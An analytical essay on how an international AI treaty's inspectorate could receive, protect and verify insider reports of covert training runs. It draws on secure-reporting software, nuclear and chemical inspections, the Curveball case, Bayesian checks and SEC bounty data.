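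The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where people can check on progress and answer follow-up questions without giving a name. The tool accepts reports in any EU language, with documents attached. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

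Fourteen working days would be too slow for the engineer, since that is nearly half of a six-week training run. An inspectorate would need someone to read new reports every day. Its acknowledgement should wait in the inbox until the engineer logs in, because whoever monitors the engineer's phone could see an email or text message.

Some regulators want to know a whistleblower's name mainly so they can ask follow-up questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts anonymous reports about nuclear plants but prefers to know who sent them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, NRC staff want to be sure they understand a report before they send inspectors, and sometimes need to ask for more information.

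An anonymous inbox offers most of the same benefit. GlobaLeaks is free software that organisations use to run their own reporting sites. According to its *Application security* page, whistleblowers use a random 16-digit receipt to return to their reports. SecureDrop, similar software for newsrooms, uses a codename that the source should memorise. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version, anyone who finds a written copy can log in as the source and read any replies the source hasn't deleted.

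The inspectorate then has to decide what to do with the report. At the NRC, a coordinator gives each report a tracking number and convenes a review board, which can order an inspection, pass the matter to another agency, refer it to the company or drop it. If the public is in immediate danger, the NRC asks the company to investigate at once. That makes sense for a dangerous reactor, but under an AI treaty, alerting the company first would give a violator time to delete the logs. The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, says in its *Letter to NRC's Lisamarie Jarriel* that the NRC could largely avoid revealing sources to companies by investigating most reports itself.

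NRC rules require staff to secure their files and share them only with people who need them, and forbid inspectors to take along documents that could reveal the source. GlobaLeaks by default deletes reports after 90 days. A treaty investigation could easily take longer, since the NRC allows itself six months even for fairly simple cases. The inspectorate could instead keep the evidence and delete anything that identifies the sender. It could still arrange asylum or a reward later, because the engineer could use the receipt to prove that they sent the report.

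The AI Office has promised not to share identifying information with third parties unless the whistleblower consents, and only three staff members receive the reports. *Article X* would let the treaty's technical body disclose an identity when "strictly necessary" and doesn't mention consent. A safer rule would require consent unless the person was in danger and nobody could reach them. The inspectorate would rarely need a name to prove a violation, since it could rely on the logs and hardware its inspectors found.

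### What anonymous systems protect against

SecureDrop's developers try to keep even the recipient from learning who the source is. *Designing the Next Generation of SecureDrop* (2025), a talk about the software, explains that the authorities can demand records from a journalist's phone company or email provider, but that a journalist can't reveal a name they don't know. Sources connect through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers so that no single one can identify both a message's sender and its destination.

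This hides the sender better than it hides the message. The Intercept's *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017) describes a flaw that an attacker could have exploited for a few seconds while the news site was first installing the software. A successful attacker could have read what sources sent, but could not have learned their internet addresses. A single page from the job scheduler might be enough to identify the engineer.

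GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* warns of the same problem. The software can't protect people who submit a document that only they owned or had recently viewed, or who tell their coworkers what they have done. It also leaves metadata, such as an author's name, in the files people upload, because investigators may need it as evidence. The developers advise recipients to print a document before sharing it with outsiders, so that they don't pass on hidden data.

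### Senders under surveillance

All of these protections depend on the sender's own device being secure. SecureDrop's developers assume that the source's computer has no malware. Spyware on the engineer's laptop, or a camera behind the desk, could capture a report before the software encrypted it. Baker and colleagues note that Tor, virtual private networks and standard website encryption also cannot secure the messages of someone under video surveillance.

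Whoever runs the local network can also see that someone is using Tor, and can block it altogether, as China does. SecureDrop's developers warn that an adversary able to observe all internet traffic could look for people who had both used Tor and read about SecureDrop. If the engineer were the only employee who had done both in the week before an inspection, the company could suspect them without breaking any encryption. AI systems that monitor staff would make such comparisons easier.

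Online channels would still be useful for people who aren't closely watched. Baker and colleagues suggest Tor for this group, which might include a cooling supplier or an electrician who has worked at a hidden site.

### Visits to a secured building

For staff under closer surveillance, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected company or state regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectorate physically secures, perhaps an office near their workplace. All of these employees go, so a visit doesn't suggest that someone has something to report. All visits last the same amount of time, because a whistleblower who stayed longer than their colleagues would stand out.

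Suppose 200 people at the engineer's company each make a 15-minute visit. Two interviewers could finish these 50 hours of visits in a week. If each person went every three months, someone who discovered a violation would wait more than six weeks on average for their next visit, and a six-week run could be over by then. Monthly visits would cut the average wait to about two weeks and take three hours of each employee's time per year, plus travel.

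Fifteen minutes may be too short for a complicated report, but the inspectorate can't invite the engineer back alone. A survey method from research on workplace harassment could provide cover for a second meeting. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, tested the method at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The researchers' summary on VoxDev gives the sample as 2,245 workers. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had complained. The researchers knew the size of that share and could correct for it. Compared with direct questions, the method raised reports of threatening behaviour by 45%, from 9.9% of workers to about 14%, and reports of physical harassment by 290%, from 1.5% to about 6%.

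An inspectorate could end each visit by asking whether the person has anything to report, and have a machine change 5% of the "no" answers to "yes". An engineer with something to report would then return for a longer meeting, as would about ten people with nothing to report, and each could say the machine had changed their answer. The number of "yes" answers alone would not reveal a violation, because the number of false ones would vary by several from month to month.

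Inspectors would also have to keep phones and recorders out of the building. Otherwise a security officer could order the engineer to record the visit and hand over the recording. Some places likewise ban photographs in voting booths so that nobody can force voters to prove how they voted.

A company might leave the best-informed people off its list. Baker and colleagues suggest checks on names, numbers and job knowledge. Inspectors could also ask every visitor who they work with most. If five cluster administrators were missing, some of the other visitors would probably name them. If an experienced researcher suddenly stopped coming, inspectors could ask why.

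The scheme can't cover everyone. At 15 minutes each, one round of visits for TSMC's roughly 100,000 employees would take 25,000 hours, so very large suppliers could send only the staff in relevant jobs. Someone who has only ever worked at an undeclared site would not be on any list. The visits are therefore better for exposing false declarations and hidden work on declared chips than for finding secret data centers.

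### When only five people knew

Even a perfectly private visit protects the engineer only until the inspectorate acts on the report. If 200 people visit in a month, the visit itself exposes nobody. But suppose only five of them knew that one job had occupied 4,000 chips for six weeks. If inspectors ask for that job by name, suspicion falls on those five, and a government willing to detain all of them doesn't need to work out which one talked. If the inspectors also mention a fault that a dozen people helped repair, the engineer may be the only person who knew about both the job and the fault.

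Reality Winner was one of the two whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity and lost it. In 2017 she mailed a classified National Security Agency report to The Intercept, which gave the government a copy while checking the story. According to an FBI affidavit, officials saw creases that suggested someone had printed the report and carried it out. Of the six people who had printed it, only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her desk computer. SecureDrop could not have prevented this, because the investigators started from the document. An inspectorate should therefore describe evidence in its own words and avoid showing anyone the original.

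The inspectorate's first follow-up question should be how many people know each fact in the report. Inspectors could then start with the most widely known fact. In the engineer's case, dozens of technicians and contractors might have noticed that the building's power use hardly fell at night. Inspectors could ask for the power records, find the pattern there, and cite it when requesting the scheduler's logs.

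Inspectors would also need a plausible reason to visit other than a report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models cases in which a wrongdoer can threaten potential whistleblowers. If the authorities intervene only after a report, the wrongdoer learns from each intervention that someone talked, which makes threats of retaliation more effective. Authorities that respond too readily to reports can therefore stop receiving them. Random inspections help because they make an inspector's arrival weaker evidence that someone has reported.

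For example, suppose the company believes there is a 5% chance (q) each month that one of the five will report it, and that a report always leads to an inspection that month. If r is the monthly chance of a random inspection, the chance that a given inspection followed a report is q / (q + (1 − q)r).

| Monthly chance of a random inspection | Chance that an inspection followed a report | Average chance that any one of the five is the source |
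|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 5% | 51% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |

This protection requires many inspections. In a country with 100 declared data centers, giving each one a 20% chance of inspection every month means about 20 random inspections a month. *Article X* would allow only 20 challenge inspections per country per year, so most of the random inspections would have to be routine ones. Random inspections of declared sites would not explain why inspectors had gone to an unmarked warehouse. The inspectorate could look for satellite images or customs records that also pointed there, so that the state could not be sure the information came from a person.

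Waiting a few weeks before acting might also protect the engineer, but it could let the training run finish. The inspectorate could describe its plan to the engineer and ask whether it would reveal their identity. It should be equally careful about what it tells the council that approves challenge inspections, because the accused state may have a seat on it. The council needs to know the site and the suspected violation, but usually not what the witness saw.

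### Who should run the channel?

Nuclear and chemical inspectorates offer little precedent for taking reports from insiders. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA judges a country by what the country reports, what inspectors find, and other information such as news articles and what states volunteer about one another. None of these sources is a dedicated channel for insiders. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, so an insider's account may reach it only if a government chooses to pass it on.

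The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced by Acts Online, lets its inspectors interview eyewitnesses when they investigate an alleged chemical attack. This provision doesn't help someone who wants to report a secret program before an investigation has begun.

If the AI inspectorate ran its own channel, it could compare each report with the declarations and act quickly. Its staff could also have legal immunity. OPCW inspectors have the privileges of diplomats, according to guidance from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC). A charity or law firm would normally have no such protection from a police search. The main danger is infiltration, because the inspectorate's staff would come from member states and one disloyal official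 could expose many sources. A small, separate intake unit would limit the damage. GlobaLeaks similarly separates the administrators who maintain a reporting site from the people who can read the reports.

The domestic channels that *Article X* requires would work well against a company hiding a training run from its own government. But if the government had ordered the run, an engineer who used those channels would be reporting it to the government responsible. A rival government has more reason to protect the engineer and can offer asylum, but it may also press for secrets unrelated to the treaty. An authority without its own frontier AI program would have less reason to seek those secrets. The EU's AI Office already accepts reports from people outside the EU, though AIWI warns that an employee in California would not get EU protection from retaliation.

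Some insiders will not trust any government or international body. Beri and Baker recommend letting whistleblowers report through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. SecureDrop's developers expect any organisation that hosts the software to resist demands to identify sources. Resisting would be easier in a country that is not a party to the dispute. But an intermediary can't order an inspection, and it gives intelligence services another place to break into.

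The best arrangement is probably for the inspectorate to run the main reporting channel and for an independent organisation to advise whistleblowers and run a second channel. If the inspectorate ignored a report sent through the second channel, the independent organisation would know.

### Could the visits become licensed espionage?

A security official might see the visits as legalized espionage. Foreign officials would regularly meet alone with the people who know most about a country's AI, in a room that the country's security service could not monitor. They could ask about a new training method or offer money for it.

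Baker and colleagues think states may accept a formal program as legitimate, unlike spying. The agreed limits on what employees may disclose and what interviewers may ask would apply equally to both sides. If an interviewer pressed for a trade secret, the employee could tell the company afterwards.

The permitted questions could reveal a source. If interviewers asked only the cluster staff about jobs run on certain dates, someone would mention it to a manager, and the company could guess that there had been a report. Interviewers should therefore ask everyone in the same role the same questions at every visit.

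Chemical inspectors already accept some comparable limits. According to NACWC, inspections begin with a briefing of up to three hours on access restrictions and confidentiality rules. States can also reject individual inspectors in advance, and an AI treaty could let them reject interviewers in the same way. Two interviewers from different neutral countries would be safer than two from rival countries. Pairing rivals would make it harder for either to recruit a spy, but a Chinese engineer might not report a Chinese project in front of a Chinese official.

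These rules protect trade secrets better than they prevent recruitment, because an employee who accepts a bribe will not report it. The added risk is fairly small for a commercial laboratory, whose researchers already meet foreigners at conferences and online. It is much larger for a military project whose staff rarely meet foreigners, and a government could reasonably refuse to send them.

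## How could inspectors tell a true report from a false or planted one?

A channel that makes it safer to report a violation also makes it safer to file a false report. If inspectors believed every report, they would search innocent companies. But they shouldn't demand proof at the outset, because that would turn away an engineer who has seen a suspicious computing job and can't take the logs home. They need a way to test reports within days without revealing who sent them.

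| Why a report is misleading | Example | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A technician mistakes a large permitted job for a banned one | The inspectorate's own record of approved jobs |
| Grudge | A dismissed administrator exaggerates a small, legal run | Power records for the same weeks |
| Invention for a reward | Someone who wants asylum describes a secret site that doesn't exist | Evidence of where the person worked, and when |
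| A rival state's plant | An intelligence service coaches an employee to report a clean site so that inspectors will see its newest technology | A second witness whom the inspectors choose |
| A violator's decoy | A company with a hidden run tells a loyal employee to report one of its clean sites | Little, before an inspection |

A government violating the agreement would plant a false report to discredit the whistleblowing channel. After inspectors found nothing, it could ridicule them in public and cite the failed inspection when resisting the next one.

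Bad motives are a poor guide to whether a report is true. A third of the successful whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample held a grudge but were still right. Inspectors can use a motive to work out how a report might be wrong, but they still have to check the facts.

### Curveball

The best-known false report about a secret weapons program came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks. He claimed that one truck had begun production as early as 1997 and that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 people.

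According to Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, the BND shared the story with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, which shared it with the CIA. Janabi, codenamed Curveball, spoke English and Arabic. The Germans translated his words into German, and the Americans translated them back into English. The DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

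The BND refused to let the CIA question him. The DIA saw itself as a conduit and left analysts to judge his reliability. The analysts could tell whether his story was technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he claimed. Hansen uses the case to illustrate the general problem that a government relying on another country's source is one step removed from vetting that source.

Several warnings cast doubt on Janabi's account. In mid-2000 the BND met his former boss, who denied that the trucks existed or that the accident had happened. In a Guardian interview republished by Common Dreams (2011), Janabi recalled that he backed down when the Germans confronted him with this. In 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks had used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another friendly intelligence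 service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator, although it still believed much of his account.

Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, wrote that a German official privately warned him about Curveball in autumn 2002, and that he passed his doubts on. The CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, denied being told. Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. At a meeting that December, an analyst defended Curveball, saying his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. An operations officer replied that the matching details showed only that Curveball had been to the site, and that he could have found some of those details in public sources.

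Much of the apparent support for Curveball's account was worthless. Three other informants had each provided one report about mobile laboratories. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, and analysts used it again within months. CIA staff also believed that American contractors had built a working copy of Curveball's design, though this would have shown only that such a truck was possible. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the arms-control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that only drawings existed.

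American intelligence agencies had earlier judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, largely because of Curveball, they declared with high confidence that Iraq had them. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the trucks to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 and said other sources had corroborated Curveball's account. The United States invaded Iraq the next month. The Bush administration had other arguments for the war, so the invasion might have happened without Curveball.

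Investigators in Iraq found no mobile laboratories. Travel records showed that Curveball had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident, and his supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the program began. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he admitted inventing the story and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

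The CIA suspected he had also wanted permanent asylum. He said German officials had hinted that his pregnant wife might not be allowed to join him unless he cooperated. An AI treaty that offered asylum could create the same temptation. The inspectorate could reduce it by basing asylum on the danger a person faces, so that nobody has to keep producing new revelations to stay.

### How the IAEA tested documents about Iran

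The IAEA handled a similar problem more carefully. In 2005 it learned of more than a thousand pages of documents, supplied by a member state, about suspected nuclear weapons work in Iran. According to IAEA (2011), the agency questioned that state about its forensic tests and underlying sources. It compared the documents with purchase, travel and financial records from more than ten other states, and with satellite images and its own inspections. Its staff also interviewed people who had taken part in relevant activities, including a leading figure in the black market that had supplied Iran. The names, dates and technical details were consistent.

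The agency also let the accused state answer. Iran replied in 2008 with 117 pages that confirmed some of the names, places and organisations but dismissed the documents as "forged". An Iranian rebuttal, Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, says that neither Iran nor the agency ever saw the originals, only electronic files. Iran had an interest in attacking the evidence, but someone accused on the basis of a copy has less chance to show that it is fake.

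Some people at the agency had doubts too. Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) cites Robert Kelley, a former inspector, on a two-page document about a bomb component. Kelley said that Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director, did not find it credible because it had no identifiable source, official markings or chain of custody (a record of who had held it). ElBaradei resisted pressure to publish the allegations in 2009. His successor, Yukiya Amano, published them in 2011 and called the information "overall, credible", which allowed that some of it could be wrong.

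The IAEA gave its conclusions in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), after written questions, seven days of expert meetings and five days of site visits. It judged that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating weapons-related work until the end of 2003, and that later activities were not part of a coordinated effort. Iran denied having a weapons programme but confirmed much of what the agency had heard about the organisation.

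Other suspicions were not confirmed. In 2011 inspectors measured nearly 20 kilograms less uranium at one laboratory than Iran had declared. The agency looked at the figures again in 2014 and decided the discrepancy was within the normal uncertainty of such measurements.

The agency was equally cautious in 2018, after Israeli agents stole 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from a Tehran warehouse. Those figures come from FDD (2019), an American advocacy group that wants the agency to be tougher on Iran. Israel's prime minister wanted a new investigation, but Amano said inspectors first had to verify the material was authentic, as Bloomberg's *Iran Monitors Need Time to Assess Stolen Israeli Nuclear Cache* reported.

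Ten years passed between the first documents and the final assessment, partly because of this care and partly because Iran refused to discuss the allegations substantively for several years after August 2008. An AI inspectorate investigating a six-week training run would need to use the same kinds of evidence much faster.

### What one report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a single report is rarely enough. Suppose that 2% of sites are violating the treaty, that a violation produces a report 30% of the time, and that a clean site produces a false one 3% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since no such treaty exists to supply real ones. The chance that a reported site is guilty is then:

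(0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 17%

Among 10,000 sites, 200 would be guilty, and 60 of those would produce a report. The 9,800 clean sites would produce 294 reports. Most reports would be false, even though a guilty site is ten times as likely to produce one, because clean sites far outnumber guilty ones.

Now suppose inspectors check the power records, and a suspicious pattern is also ten times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one (80% compared with 8%). If they find the pattern, the odds rise tenfold, from 60:294 to 600:294.

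| What inspectors know | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| No report | 1.5% |
| One report | 17% |
| One report, and the power records look normal | 4% |
| One report, and the power records look suspicious | 67% |
| One report, suspicious power records and a second check of equal strength | 95% |

The silence of insiders is therefore weak evidence of compliance, since it lowers the chance of a violation only from 2% to 1.5%.

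The calculation works only if the checks are independent. A second witness who heard the story from the first adds almost no evidence. Curveball's defenders made a similar mistake when they counted a known fabricator as corroboration.

A rival state could also weaken the channel by flooding it with false reports. If these came from 12% of clean sites instead of 3%, a site with a report against it would have only a 5% chance of being in violation, and a suspicious power record would raise that to 34%. Inspectors would have to sort reports in bulk, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission already does with tens of thousands of tips a year.

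### Checking the engineer's report

Inspectors should start with checks that the company can't notice. They could ask the engineer about shifts, duties and colleagues, and compare the answers with the staff lists that the company provides for regular inspections. This can confirm that an anonymous sender does the job they claim to do, even if they don't give a name. Inspectors should also ask what the engineer saw firsthand and what they learned from someone else. Checking Curveball's employment and travel would have exposed his false claims, but inspectors can't just phone the engineer's employer, because that could reveal who the engineer is.

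Inspectors would then ask for details about the violation itself that only an insider could know. A floor plan would show only that the engineer had been inside the building, but the hidden job's name, its start date and the serial numbers of the chips that failed would be much harder to guess. Inspectors could immediately check some of the serial numbers against the treaty's register.

Interviewers must not supply the answers. Janabi claimed that German officials gave him a chemical engineering handbook to help him communicate, and asked him questions that any engineer in the field could have answered. UNSCOM's chairman made a smaller mistake with Hussein Kamel by suggesting the number of warheads to him.

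Inspectors would next look for physical or documentary evidence from someone other than the engineer. An electricity supplier could show that the building's load hardly fell at night, and a cable supplier could confirm an order for fast connections. Inspectors could then look for a second witness during their regular visits to the company. They should choose this witness themselves, because a state that coached the engineer to lie could also coach a witness it put forward.

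### What to do while the evidence is unclear

Baker and colleagues propose five escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The table lists the risks that would arise if the finding came from an insider.

| Response | What it involves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The state explains the finding, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts | It warns a violator, who can delete the logs |
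| Focused investigation | Inspectors check more of the site's chips, jobs and staff than usual | The choice of targets may reveal the source |
| More intrusive verification | Tests reveal more information, and inspectors may eventually read the company's code | It may give a rival the secrets it planted the report to get |
| Precautionary pause | The company turns off some or all of its declared clusters | It is expensive, and a hidden cluster keeps running |
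| Partial penalty | States impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability | They may punish an innocent company |

After an insider report, inspectors should usually finish the quiet checks and secure copies of any records held outside the company before asking for clarification. Asking for clarification first is sensible when a sensor gives an odd reading.

A pause could be worth its cost even before the evidence is conclusive. Turning off the 4,000 chips in the engineer's case for a week would cost about $1.3 million at $2 per H100-hour. That seems reasonable when the chance of a violation is 67%, especially if the treaty compensates companies that turn out to be innocent. Turning off every cluster a company owns would cost far more, and competitors might send false reports to trigger such a shutdown.

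A partial penalty is the hardest response to defend. Baker and colleagues include it because a state might otherwise commit a series of small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. It therefore suits a pattern of unexplained findings better than a single report.

A challenge inspection could settle the matter more quickly. *Article X* lets any party request one, and the Executive Council can also propose one based on the inspectorate's own analysis. A majority of the council must approve it. The inspected state then has 24 hours to give access, during which officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, so the inspectorate prepares lists of acceptable people in advance.

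In twenty-four hours, a company could erase almost any log but could not remove 4,000 chips from a watched building. Inspectors should therefore know before they arrive which evidence would remain. They could look for the fast cables and compare the electricity supplier's records with any logs the company still has.

Each country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council can change this limit by a majority vote. In the Bayes example, 20 inspections based on reports alone would reach about three guilty sites on average. If inspectors went only where one independent check had also succeeded, they would reach about 13. The limit protects states from harassment, but a violator could also use it up with decoys. If 20 false reports led to inspections, the country would face no more challenge inspections that year.

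### Forgeries made with AI

Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI lets any fabricator make convincing photographs, videos and documents, which once required an intelligence agency's help. Mulligan describes how an informant could give a language model colleagues' names, an organisation's structure and some past reports, and get back plausible new stories. The model could also invent a backstory for someone who never had access to secrets.

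AI has little effect on how easily someone can fake a single page from a job scheduler, because the page is plain text that anyone could always have typed. The bigger change is that one person can now produce hundreds of consistent pages, with matching photographs and emails. The volume and internal consistency of the Iranian documents counted in their favour in 2011, but would be much weaker evidence of authenticity today.

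Inspectors can compare a document with records that the forger could not alter. For example, the treaty could require companies to send the inspectorate a cryptographic hash of each day's scheduler log. If a report later included a suspicious page from a log, inspectors could ask for that day's full log and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since. If the page was missing from the full log, it might be a forgery, or the company might have falsified the log before sending the hash, so inspectors would still need the power records or another witness.

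Meeting the whistleblower in person also helps. Mulligan expects face-to-face contact to become more valuable as people lose trust in electronic messages. He cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy by watching their faces, but expects it to do worse outside the laboratory. Such a system could not detect an honest mistake and would be useless for an anonymous message.

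A guilty state could also claim that genuine evidence was AI-made. Inspectors can avoid much of this argument by using a whistleblower's document to decide where to look. If they find the hidden job in the company's own records, they no longer need to prove that the engineer's page was real, or show it to anyone.

### Penalties for lying

*Article X* protects only people who report in good faith, but it sets no penalty for deliberate lies. A treaty could add one. The penalty should apply only when the inspectorate can show that the person knew the report was false. If every unconfirmed report could lead to prosecution, people like the engineer would keep quiet. The accused government should have no say in deciding whether the person lied, because it could accuse every whistleblower of lying.

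Someone who files a false report can't be punished if they stay anonymous, and they may expect protection if they work for a foreign intelligence service. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only for allegations that inspectors can confirm independently, which removes the profit from inventing them. The treaty could also prohibit states from planting false reports and punish violations, for example by taking away a state's right to request challenge inspections.

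## Would paying for reports bring more of them?

A bounty is a payment to a whistleblower whose report leads to a confirmed violation. Bounties seem to bring in more reports of corporate fraud, including good ones. But the best-known programs pay out of fines, and a government that breaks an AI treaty may never pay a fine.

### How the SEC pays whistleblowers

The usual model is the program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Congress created it in 2010, and Scher notes that it has since paid out more than $2 billion. It works like this:

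1. Someone sends the SEC original information about a possible violation. It must come from their own knowledge or analysis, and they must send it before the agency asks them about the subject.
2. People who want to stay anonymous file through a lawyer. They have to identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them, but the agency doesn't publish their names.
3. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice online, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award.
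4. The SEC decides whether the information helped the case. If it did, the award is 10–30% of the money collected, shared among all the whistleblowers who qualify.
5. The SEC pays from a fund that it fills with violators' money.

The percentage depends mainly on how much the information mattered. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers normally get the full 30% if that is $5 million or less and they did nothing wrong themselves. That year the agency cut eight awards because people waited too long to report, and four because they took part in the misconduct or profited from it.

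The award is a share of what the SEC collects, which can be much less than the penalty it announces. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and documents and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The whistleblower received nothing at that point because the SEC had not collected any money.

| Fiscal year | People given awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
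| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The 2026 figures come from Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, and the 2023 figures from Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. The awards behind these averages are very unequal. Wang found that nearly 90% of the $88 million the SEC had awarded so far in fiscal 2026 had gone to three people, while 14 others had received less than $500,000 each. The largest award, more than $50 million, went to someone who provided information early in an investigation of a company that had misled investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

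Most tips don't lead to a reward. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and 27,000 in fiscal 2025, but the same two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips and about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. Excluding theirs, there were about 230 tips for every person rewarded in 2024 and about 310 in 2025. These ratios are only a rough guide to anyone's chances, because most people rewarded in a given year sent their tips years earlier.

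Tips from everyone else rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000 between those two years, although total awards fell by three-quarters. So potential whistleblowers don't seem to respond quickly to smaller payouts. They may not know about them, or they may be hoping for one of the rare large awards. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer quoted by Wang, argues that the SEC needs large awards to attract senior executives. He has a professional interest in large awards, but he could be right even though tips rose, since the extra ones may not come from senior people. Awards may also stay small for a while, since the money the SEC wins in its cases has continued to decline. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the fiscal 2026 total at only about $1.1 billion.

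China was among the five foreign countries from which the SEC received the most tips in fiscal 2025. This is encouraging for a treaty because it means some people there are already willing to report to an American agency. But they were reporting financial misconduct, which is much less dangerous than exposing a state secret.

### Do rewards raise reporting?

The SEC received about 3,000 tips in 2012, its program's first full year, and roughly nine times as many in fiscal 2025. That doesn't prove money caused the increase, because the program also became better known. Better evidence comes from comparing people who could earn a reward with people who could not.

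*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC program existed. A different law, the False Claims Act, already let people who exposed fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered. This mattered most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare workers might have other reasons to report fraud, such as the harm it can do to patients. But the gap is large, and it appeared even though most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or been pushed aside.

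A later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), dealt with that problem by looking at American appeals court rulings that made it easier or harder to win a reward under the False Claims Act. Where rulings strengthened the incentive, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated the cases for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

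Laboratory experiments allow cleaner comparisons, but participants don't risk their careers or prison, as real whistleblowers might. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo had participants play employees who could report a manager for breaking a rule at the public's expense. Financial rewards made them significantly more likely to report. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments also supports the view that rewards increase reporting.

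Taken together, this is good evidence that a bounty would bring in more reports about companies. It is weaker evidence about covert state projects, because nearly all of it concerns Americans reporting to their own government, which had promised to protect them and could make the company pay.

### How large would an AI bounty have to be?

Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, concluded that the best reward rises with both the violator's gain and the whistleblower's personal cost. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a company would gain G from a violation and pay a fine of F if its one informed employee reported it. The violation stops being profitable once the chance of a report reaches G/F. If the cost of reporting is equally likely to be anything from zero to C, and the employee cares only about money, an expected payment of R produces a report with probability R/C.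 The payment that makes the violation unprofitable is therefore:

R = C × G/F

If the company's gain is $1 billion, the fine is $4 billion and the employee's cost could be as high as $40 million, the expected payment has to be $10 million. Doubling either the gain or the maximum cost raises the expected payment to $20 million.

The expected value of a bounty is less than the advertised amount, because the whistleblower may never be paid. Suppose an AI researcher expects to lose $20 million in shares and future pay by reporting a covert training run, and thinks there is a 25% chance of receiving the award. If money is the researcher's only motive, the award has to be at least $80 million ($20 million ÷ 0.25).

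| Expected loss | Award needed at a 10% chance of payment | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $5 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| $2 million | $20 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| $20 million | $200 million | $80 million | $40 million |

The middle row is close to the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk in 2024. The top row might fit a cluster administrator or contractor who expected to lose a few years' pay. These workers can have excellent evidence of a hidden run, and a bounty that would barely interest a star researcher could change their lives. A treaty with a limited budget would probably get more reports by making sure these workers knew about the bounty than by trying to outbid the best-paid scientists' shares.

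Most people are more averse to risk than the calculation assumes. Economists often model this aversion by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. If the researcher has $30 million and would have $10 million after reporting without an award, the award needed at a 25% chance of payment rises from $80 million to $800 million. At a 50% chance, it falls back to $80 million, so doubling the chance of payment does as much for this researcher as making the award ten times larger.

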